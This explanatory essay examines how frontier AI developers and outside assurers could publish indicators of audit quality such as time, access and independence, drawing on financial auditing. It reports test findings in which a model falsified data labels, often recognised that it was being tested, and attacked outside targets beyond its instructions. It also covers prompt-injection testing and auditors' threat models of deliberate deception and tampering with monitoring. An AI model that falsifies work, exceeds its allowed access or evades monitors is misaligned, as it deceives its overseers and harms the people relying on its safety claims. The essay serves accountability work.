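# Publishing Indicators of the Quality of Third-Party Safety Assurance at Frontier AI Companies

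## What third-party safety assurance is, and what outsiders can see of it

In third-party safety assurance, an independent body examines a developer's safety claims and reports to the people who rely on them. In artificial intelligence, the practice has developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers claim, for example, that a model refuses to help build weapons, that it resists attempts to trick it, or that staff monitor for misuse and can stop it. Outsiders can rarely check these claims themselves because much of the evidence is confidential and most customers lack the expertise to interpret it.

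Third-party safety assurance involves three parties. The developer makes a claim, an outside assurer (which may call itself an auditor, an evaluator or a verifier) examines it, and external users rely on the result. These users are businesses that buy access to the model, insurers, investors, individual users and the public. Accountants use the same three roles. In ISAE 3000, their international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, the roles are called the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. An expert who tests a model and reports only to the developer may do useful work, but doesn't provide assurance in this sense, because the people who rely on the claim learn nothing from the test.

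External users are usually absent when the developer and the assurer agree on the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically share non-public information with outside assessors under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what is published. The paper proposes a new auditing profession, and several of its more than forty contributors have an interest in that profession's growth because they work for organisations that test models or underwrite AI risk. Its description of current contracts is still the most detailed starting point available.

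### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between activities that people in the industry often treat as one. *Evaluation* measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. For example, a tester might send a model a thousand malicious prompts and count the refusals. *Verification* checks whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. An assurer might also go through a company's logs to verify that it monitors all the traffic it claims to monitor.

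An *audit* is more systematic than either. A qualified party examines evidence to assure others that stated information is accurate, that a company meets the applicable standards, or both. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI audits both to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They also want the auditor to have deep access to non-public information.

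An excellent evaluation can still leave all of the developer's claims untested, and it can produce a number with nothing to compare it to. An audit measures against criteria, so the company can fail it. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist. They nonetheless count the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit can give. These two judgments are slightly inconsistent, but it is clear from them that most outside work on frontier models so far is evaluation.

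### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants developed two standard levels of assurance, which proposals for AI tend to borrow. For *reasonable assurance*, the assurer gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion directly. For *limited assurance*, the assurer does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether the work turned up any sign of a problem.

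Take a made-up claim that a developer monitors all of a model's use of software tools. The conclusions would read roughly as follows:

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the developer's statement is correct in all material respects."
- **Limited assurance:** "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the statement contains a material error."

Neither sentence is a guarantee. The limited form is also easy to read too much into, because it is true whether the assurer found nothing after looking in many places or after looking in only three. Accounting standards set a minimum amount of work that an assurer must do to support the sentence. Frontier AI has no settled minimum, so a reader has to find out what the assurer did.

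### How safe the system is, what the assurer concluded, and how good the work was

A developer can publish information about how safe its system is, what the assurer concluded, and how good the assurer's work was. In practice, a developer may publish some of this information without the rest, as an entry in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's behaviour, risks and safeguards at release. OpenAI published this one on September 3, 2026 and amended it several times that month.

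Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tested Astra on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. On those figures alone, a reader would conclude that Astra was roughly 200 times safer than Sol on this task.

Apollo was far more cautious, concluding that low rates of misbehaviour here "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". This was because the testing window was short and Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably in a test (in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort). OpenAI reported that the window was "three days overall", with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) visible for two of them.

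The three days and the two days are facts about the assurer's work. Such facts or measures are called *safety-assurance indicators* when someone publishes them so that external users can judge the assurance. They don't show whether the system itself is safe, because an assurer can do good or bad work whether the model is safe or dangerous. Financial auditing has similar measures, called audit quality indicators, such as the workload of the partner in charge or the findings of inspectors. For AI, hardly anyone has worked out which indicators to include.

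The idea that outsiders should be able to see how the checking went has official support. In its 2024 report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that transparency about an audit's methods and goals "may be the most important check on quality". NTIA was discussing whether auditors should need certificates, and it worried that strict credentials would shrink an already small supply of qualified people. The footnote offers weak support for the claim. It cites a comment from the accounting firm PwC, which wanted reports to specify the type of assurance, the scope of the procedures and the framework behind them. These details would help a reader, but an assurer could supply them all and still have done poor work.

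### What a customer can learn from the Astra card

OpenAI names five outside bodies that evaluated Astra: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; Apollo Research; SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks; Irregular, a security laboratory; and Gray Swan, which develops automated attacks on AI systems. The table shows what the entries on their evaluations contain.

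| Outside body | What it tested | Access, according to the entry | Time, according to the entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Attacks outside the scope of a task; sabotage of safety research; how easily monitors could follow the model's reasoning | Implied: the findings refer to the model's raw chain of thought | "a limited amount of testing time" for the work on monitoring; no figure |
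| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six test environments | Near-final version; chain of thought visible for part of the period | Three days |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, practical tasks, refusals | Pre-release version, a version without the usual refusals, and two configurations with safeguards | None |
| Irregular | Offensive cyber capabilities, in three test suites | Isolated environments without public internet; version of the model not specified | None |
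| Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in outside content | "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | None |

The names are useful because a customer can look up the organizations and ask them questions. Other developers disclose less. In its account of the release process, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions only that "third-party evaluators" had an early snapshot of the model to test its refusals. xAI adds that results come from the final version unless it notes otherwise, but a reader of that passage can't tell who the evaluators were or how close their snapshot was to the final version.

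Even within the Astra card, the detail on access varies by evaluator. According to its entry, SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production classifiers (automated filters on dangerous requests) switched off, to bring out everything the model could do. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting real security flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor. It is unclear from Irregular's entry whether the tested version had its safeguards on, so a customer cannot tell whether that result applies to the product on sale or to a version with fewer restrictions.

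Only Apollo's entry gives a number for the time available. UK AISI did explain that, because time was short, it could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch the model when it works as an agent, and it made no claims about how monitorable the model is overall.

The five entries contain nothing on who paid for the work or whether the bodies were free to publish their own accounts. Commenters told NTIA that auditors who meet every formal test of independence can still be "captured" by those who pay them, and NTIA itself noted that nondisclosure agreements can limit what testers share with the public. Nothing in the Astra card suggests that either happened here, and OpenAI published some outside findings that are plainly unwelcome to it. In UK AISI's simulations, for example, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and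 in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But the entries don't give customers the facts they would need to rule out pressure on the assurer.

These entries are also all evaluations. UK AISI "found no instances" of Astra sabotaging safety research in one of its tests. This is worded like a limited-assurance conclusion, but it is a count from a test, with no accompanying claim by the developer and no criteria for a pass. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for public launch, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on those safeguards, without the details that might help attackers.

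This card is fairly informative by the standards of the field. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and that developers sometimes don't name them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had already credited OpenAI with "Strong external testing" in July. A rating like that may steer a customer towards a developer that lets more outsiders in, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether three days were enough for Apollo.

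### What external users have to decide

A business customer has to decide whether to use a model for a particular job, and with what extra controls. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would save each firm from having to do its own examination, and would help it show that it took reasonable care if something later went wrong. Both benefits depend on how well the audit matches the firm's use of the model. A bank that wants an AI agent to read customers' email has good reason to study Gray Swan's results, which come from a version with safeguards, and little reason to study SecureBio's. Above all, the bank needs to know that somebody examined the configuration it will run.

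Insurers must decide whether to cover AI-related losses, at what price and with which exclusions. Some already exclude these losses entirely. Brundage and colleagues distinguish cover for developers from cover for the businesses that build on their models, and expect audits to help with both by giving underwriters standardised data on risk. An insurer compares companies, so it needs the same facts in the same form from each. It also sells cover for months ahead based on tests done before the policy starts. Developers often update their systems without letting assurers examine them again, so an underwriter would want to know which changes invalidate the earlier results.

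Investors are concerned with the whole company over a period of years. They also have to consider the conduct of its rivals, because one accident can set back a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Investors therefore have reason to ask about governance, information security and who has the authority to stop a release. Outside assessments seldom address these questions. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors concentrate on technical systems, often on the model alone, and the five entries in the Astra card fit that pattern.

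Individual users decide whether to believe an answer about their medication, hand over private files, or let a child talk to a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues centre their discussion of confident adoption on organisations, so we have to infer what individuals need. Individuals will spend a few seconds on the question and cannot negotiate terms. Any information about safety assurance longer than a line or two will reach them, if at all, through journalists, consumer groups or regulators. People who never use the model still bear some of the risk, for example when a criminal uses it against them. They face a political decision about how much outside scrutiny to demand.

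There are four main views of what these people should see:

- The assurer should publish a single audit conclusion, a statement in standard form that a reader can act on without studying the work behind it.
- Developers or assurers should publish indicators of how good the checking was, such as the assurer's time, access and independence, so that readers can tell a deep examination from a shallow one.
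- The developer should publish the argument that the system is safe together with its limits, for instance as a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).
- The public should see little beyond proof that someone qualified looked, while the details go to people who can keep them confidential.

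## The case for a single audit conclusion

Supporters of a single conclusion want AI assurers to copy financial auditors. An auditor spends months inside a company, then reports the result in one standard sentence to shareholders, few of whom could repeat the work or would want to.

### How a financial auditor reaches one opinion

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that much of the world follows. Its *Reporting on Audited Financial Statements* (2015) contains ISA 700 (Revised), the standard on forming an opinion. It requires the auditor to decide whether management prepared the accounts "in all material respects, in accordance with the applicable financial reporting framework", a body of published rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. The auditor therefore doesn't have to decide whether the company is well run or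 a good investment.

The threshold is whether misstatements are material, meaning that they "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". Auditors turn this threshold into a sum of money early in the audit. The standard on materiality (ISA 320) gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer.

Suppose a manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of £40 million, and the auditor sets materiality at £2 million. The company issued £300 million of invoices during the year, too many to check individually. The auditor draws a sample in which every invoice has a chance of selection, compares it with delivery records, and finds that the company overstated the sampled sales by 0.3%, which projects to about £0.9 million across all the invoices. The auditor also thinks that management's estimate of future warranty costs is £1.4 million too low.

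Neither error reaches £2 million. But ISA 700 requires the auditor to consider uncorrected misstatements together as well as one by one, and both of these inflate profit, by £2.3 million in total. So the auditor asks management to correct the accounts. (In practice auditors plan their tests around a figure below £2 million, to leave room for errors they miss.)

If management raises the warranty estimate, only the £0.9 million remains, and the auditor can give an *unmodified* (also called unqualified or clean) opinion. This opinion states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position, or "give a true and fair view" of it. The IAASB treats the two phrases as equivalent.

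If management refuses, the auditor has to modify the opinion. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor’s Report* governs that case. The type of opinion depends on what went wrong and how far it spreads:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion ("except for...") | Adverse opinion |
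| The auditor can't get enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is *pervasive* if it isn't confined to particular items in the accounts, if it involves a substantial part of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding them. A dispute over one warranty estimate would probably lead to a qualified opinion. If the manufacturer had lost most of its sales records, the auditor would have to disclaim, which means giving no opinion.

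Even when the opinion is clean, the auditor must state in the report that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. ISAE 3000 allows the same four outcomes for claims outside the financial accounts. Accountants therefore already have standard wording for a conclusion about a developer's safety claim, provided they can examine the claim.

### What readers gain from the standard form

The IAASB defends standard wording mainly because it makes reports comparable. Consistent reports let readers recognise an audit done to global standards, and help them "identify unusual circumstances when they occur". Someone who has read a hundred clean opinions will notice the words "except for" at once. An insurer comparing five AI developers would want to spot exceptions as easily.

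A single conclusion is also short enough for individual users to read in a few seconds, and a small business can act on it without hiring a specialist.

Contracts and laws can refer to a standard conclusion too. A bank can require a borrower to deliver accounts with an unqualified opinion every year and treat anything else as a default. US securities regulators generally won't accept accounts if the auditor qualified the opinion over the accounting or over missing evidence. The EU's AI Act makes third-party conformity assessment a condition of market access for some high-risk systems, as Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* notes.

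The word "audit" in a contract is only useful if a standard defines it. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She has a commercial interest, because her firm sells AI assurance, but the objection is sound.

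A single signed conclusion can also make it easier to hold the auditor liable, because it gives a claimant a more definite statement to challenge than a long report full of caveats. In the United States, investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor if the audited accounts were materially false and the auditor consented to its opinion appearing in the registration document. The auditor then has to show that it investigated reasonably. But liability is limited even in accounting. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the UK's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the statutory audit to buy shares. A signed AI safety opinion would likewise protect outsiders only to the extent that the law let them sue.

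A single conclusion that is either clean or not also gives the auditor bargaining power. In the example above, the auditor got its correction before publication because management wanted a clean opinion and the auditor could withhold it. If the auditor had been writing a narrative report, management might have accepted one more critical paragraph instead. Much of the benefit to the public comes from corrections like this, which never appear in the report. This may be the best argument for the single form, though nobody seems to have made it in print for AI safety.

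### How the auditor's report grew longer

Investors were not fully satisfied with a one-sentence opinion, because a company that barely passed got the same clean opinion as one that passed easily. The 2008 financial crisis made many investors want to know more, and regulators responded by expanding the audit report but keeping the opinion.

The UK acted first, in 2013, and the IAASB then required auditors of listed companies to communicate *key audit matters* for financial periods ending on or after December 15, 2016. These are the matters the auditor judged most significant in that year's audit, and the auditor must explain why each one mattered and how the audit dealt with it. Since 2019, the United States has required a close equivalent, *critical audit matters*, which must involve especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment by the auditor. The manufacturer's warranty estimate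 could be a key audit matter even after management corrected it. The auditor may not report a key audit matter as a substitute for qualifying the opinion.

Studies of what readers gained from expanded audit reports are mixed, but lean towards little benefit. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no significant change in how investors reacted when companies released their annual reports. *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) found that investors already knew about most of the risks from earlier company disclosures.

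By contrast, an experiment in *Do Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs in the Audit Report Change Nonprofessional Investors' Decision to Invest?* (Christensen, Glover and Wolfe, 2014) found that non-professional investors who read a critical audit matter paragraph were more likely to change their investment decision than those who read a standard report. They were also more likely to change it than those who read the same information in management's notes, so it mattered that the information came from the auditor.

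The British results give some support to the case for a single conclusion, because the short report left out little that investors didn't already know. But the law requires listed companies to publish a great deal about themselves, and AI developers publish much less about their safety work. An extra paragraph from an AI assurer might be the only place where a reader could learn of a problem.

The auditor's report has kept growing since. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to ISA 700 (Revised) and ISA 260 (Revised)* (2023) added a disclosure about the auditor rather than the accounts. The amendments followed an ethics rule that requires audit firms to disclose publicly when they have applied the stricter independence requirements for public interest entities, such as listed companies.

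### What existing AI certificates and reports conclude

Businesses that buy AI can already ask for certificates or audit opinions. How much these help depends on what the assurer's conclusion covers. The bank discussed earlier, for example, wants an AI agent to read its customers' email but worries that an attacker might hide instructions in a message.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its use of AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a successful organisation receives a certificate of conformity valid for three years, with annual surveillance audits that take about a third as long as the initial review. A companion standard from ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue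 these certificates. If the agent's supplier has a certificate, the bank knows that the supplier has an organised way of identifying and handling AI risks, but not how the agent will respond to a malicious email, because the certification body reached no conclusion about the agent.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accountant examines a service provider's controls against its Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 opinion covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 opinion also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and their results, so a customer who reads past the opinion can learn much more than from an ISO certificate. SOC 2 reports normally go to customers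 and business partners, not to the public.

For the bank, a clean SOC 2 opinion is good evidence about matters such as who can log in to the servers that store the email, but not about whether the model will ignore a hidden instruction. The criteria may eventually address AI more directly. The AICPA has proposed an update and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

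AIUC-1 comes closest to what the bank wants. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. It applies to individual agents, not whole organisations. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited by AIUC to do the audits, an independent auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC runs technical tests that include thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised as an auditor, says AIUC repeats tests of the agent's behaviour every quarter. The tests include prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that worries the bank.

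The conclusion is that the agent conforms to the AIUC-1 standard. Certificate holders sometimes claim more than that. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work for accounting firms. The certificate also doesn't cover a frontier developer's claims about the underlying model, which thousands of other customers may be using in other ways.

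AIUC has an unusual number of roles in this scheme. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), AIUC identifies gaps in the client's safeguards, works with the client to close them, and runs the technical tests before the final audit. AIUC also issues the certificate and accredits the auditors. Schellman says its own role is only that of an independent assessor. But Schellman's chief executive, Desai, writes that if an evaluator helped design the controls under review, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny", and AIUC comes close to this when it helps clients close gaps. However, an insurer that covers the agents it certifies will lose money on careless certificates, which gives it a reason to be rigorous that most auditors lack.

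In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The customer gets one conclusion about the supplier's controls and another about the agent. Together, the two would answer more of the bank's questions than either would alone. Neither addresses whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

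The British standards body BSI sells both verdicts and detailed results. Biometric Update reports that BSI's new assessment of how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product leads to a certificate and a "Mark of Trust". BSI's performance test for language-model applications instead gives the customer an evaluation that describes strengths and areas for improvement.

### Who defends the single form

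Hardly anyone has argued at length that the examination of a frontier safety claim should end in a single conclusion. The accounting profession has mostly applied its usual product, the audit opinion, to a new subject. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA that made the case for accountants as providers of AI assurance. The same month, PwC UK (2025) launched formal independent assurance over AI controls. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC hoped to build on their reputations in financial auditing, and that the work could bring in significant new revenue. These sources discuss who should do the checking but give little reason why the result should be an opinion.

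AIUC comes a little closer to an argument. Its standards lead, Emil Bender Lassen, welcomed the listing of AIUC-1 in a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, because it "promotes consistency across assurance frameworks", which is a brief form of the comparability argument.

Academics who support AI audits don't necessarily support a single conclusion either. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to mandate audits by professional auditors under set standards, and they draw openly on financial auditing. But in their main example, an auditor finds that an insurer's AI system overcharges some neighbourhoods because it relies on old accident data, then draws up a plan to fix it without issuing an opinion. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and material findings along with the conclusion. The single conclusion in AI audits is mostly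 inherited practice, and its strongest defence has to come from its record in accounting.

### The conditions it depends on

ISAE 3000 lets an assurer accept an engagement only if it can evaluate the subject consistently, against suitable criteria that readers can obtain, and expects to get the evidence it needs. Whether frontier AI can meet such conditions is a separate dispute.

The parties also need a threshold. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether an AI system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81% against expectations about its impact. Financial auditors can set a threshold because they measure misstatements in money and can compare the total with a limit. Without some common measure, two assurers could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same failures.

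Projecting from a sample also requires defining the full set of cases. The auditor in the example could project from a few invoices to all of them because the company had a complete list and every invoice had a chance of selection. An assurer who can't define the full set can still report what the tests found, but can't project from them to the remaining cases in the same way.

Readers who see only the conclusion also have to trust the person who signed it. Faveri and colleagues warn that auditors are scarce, and that competition among training and credentialing schemes could drive standards down. Established forms of assurance face similar doubts. AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. Publishing only the conclusion works only if someone other than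 the reader inspects the auditors and can punish bad work.

Lastly, the conclusion has to stay true for as long as people rely on it. A financial opinion covers a year that has already ended, so the company can't later change what the auditor examined. AI agents do change, so AIUC tests them quarterly, but a customer may still be relying on a result up to three months old.

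## The case for publishing indicators, and what they could be

Supporters of published indicators argue that a single conclusion is not enough, because two assurers can sign the same one after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion in which the auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack "within our three-week evaluation using API access". (An API lets software send requests to a model.) Without that phrase, readers could not tell whether the evaluation took an afternoon or a year.

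The missing facts can greatly affect how strong the evidence is. Suppose a trick for getting round a model's safeguards works once in every 1,000 attempts. An assurer who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success (0.999 to the power of 100), while one who makes 3,000 has about a 5% chance. Both could truthfully report that they found no way round the safeguards, but the second report is much better evidence. The calculation assumes attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the number of attempts is only a rough guide to how hard someone looked.

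### Who has asked for indicators

Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. They write that research on its design should identify "hard-to-game audit quality indicators". They don't provide a list, and in that passage the indicators are meant for the overseer and not necessarily for publication.

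Brundage and colleagues come closer to proposing published indicators when they ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good auditors are. The assessments would cover whether a report has enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They would also check reports against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access, constraints on publication and conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

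Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins, document how they manage conflicts, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review. She argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, and which safeguards they did not assess. An established assurance firm like hers can make these disclosures more easily than a new one.

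*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations. The format includes questions about whether the tested version differs from the released one, what limited publication, and how evaluators deal with "file-drawer" risks, where someone runs a test and never reports it. According to a summary by UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold hazardous data and details of successful attacks.

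These proposals are mostly lists of topics to disclose. To compare two assurers, an insurer would also need measures with fixed definitions, and so far researchers have defined such measures in detail mainly for access and overall depth.

### Grading the access: AL1 to AL3

An assurer can only find problems that the developer gives it enough access to look for. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

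With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the model's answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. *Grey-box* access adds partial information about how the model produced an answer, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token (a word or part of a word). It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. *White-box* access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings, including its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and gradients (which show how a change to the model would affect its output).

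Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box access to several versions, including one without the usual refusals; chain of thought; ability to switch safety filters on and off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects tokens, and the filters' responses | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and safety filters; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator sets |
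| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt and tools; assertions about internal tests; a list of safeguards and how well they perform | AL1 plus detailed methods of internal tests and non-public tool settings | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
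| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous capability. Black-box testing can't cover the vast number of possible inputs. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 runs, a black-box evaluator may need thousands of runs to see it. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can estimate the chance directly. Fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that the developer trained the model not to show. Charnock and colleagues also expect better access to reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat tests and see the context.

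The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed ones. Yet Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. These evaluations fall below AL1 on time, so the scale has no label for some of the best-known outside work.

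Time also does little to distinguish the levels, because AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 evaluators as lacking time to design or repeat tests, which seems inconsistent with a 20-day window. They allow developers to offer different levels for different parts of access, so a single published grade could mislead. An assurer would do better to publish three grades, such as "model AL2, information AL1, time 12 days".

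### Grading the whole audit: AAL-1 to AAL-4

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues take in the time, the access, the methods and the auditor's independence.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months on one system; black-box access to several versions; a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
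| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; grey-box access to key systems; unredacted safety cases; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains |
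| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure; several independently selected teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors accept formal statements by staff largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they gathered themselves, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 drops most of that assumption, and AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who expects a determined attempt to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea of such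 high assurance from arms control treaty verification, and they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unachievable for now.

A customer who knows an audit's AAL therefore knows which kinds of failure the audit could have missed, which the conclusion alone would not show. But Brundage and colleagues apply the accountants' term "limited assurance" to AAL-1, and they admit that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

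The two scales are also easy to confuse. AL1 describes the access the developer provided, while AAL-1 describes how much confidence the finished audit deserves, and the numbered levels don't match. Brundage and colleagues include logits (the raw scores behind each choice of token) in typical AAL-1 access, but Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box access, which starts at AL2. An auditor could therefore have more than AL1 access and still deliver only an AAL-1 audit.

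Neither scale shows whether a particular assurer did well with what it had. An auditor with AAL-2 access might spend its time on the developer's least risky product, or get most of its income from that developer.

### When the developer pays

Outside assessors get their money from philanthropy and from the AI companies they assess. An assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that assessors may also hold shares in the developer, receive bonuses linked to its performance, or later take a job there. Shares are a difficult problem because assessors recruit from AI companies, whose former staff often can't sell their holdings for some time.

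The standard cautionary example is Enron, the US energy company whose collapse in the early 2000s also discredited its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Some of that consulting meant that Andersen was auditing what it had helped design.

Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI assurers can stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers to work for. Publishing the percentage doesn't require agreeing on a limit first. An insurer can see whether a client provides 12% or 70% of the assurer's income and decide how much that matters.

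But an assurer that takes no fee isn't necessarily independent. It still needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model, and may soften its findings to keep that access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators facing a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest. So readers also need to know who controls publication.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) shows how complicated an assessor's freedom to publish can be. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. METR notes that the published report still lacks some supporting context and doesn't mark each omission. In a separate arrangement, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. An indicator that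 only recorded whether an assessor was "free to publish" would hide these differences. A useful disclosure would state who must approve the report, who can remove material, and whether the report marks its omissions.

Disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would prefer to move away from having developers pay for their own assurance, and they rule it out at AAL-3. The money could instead come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular option because there is little evidence on how well these options work.

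### A candidate set of indicators

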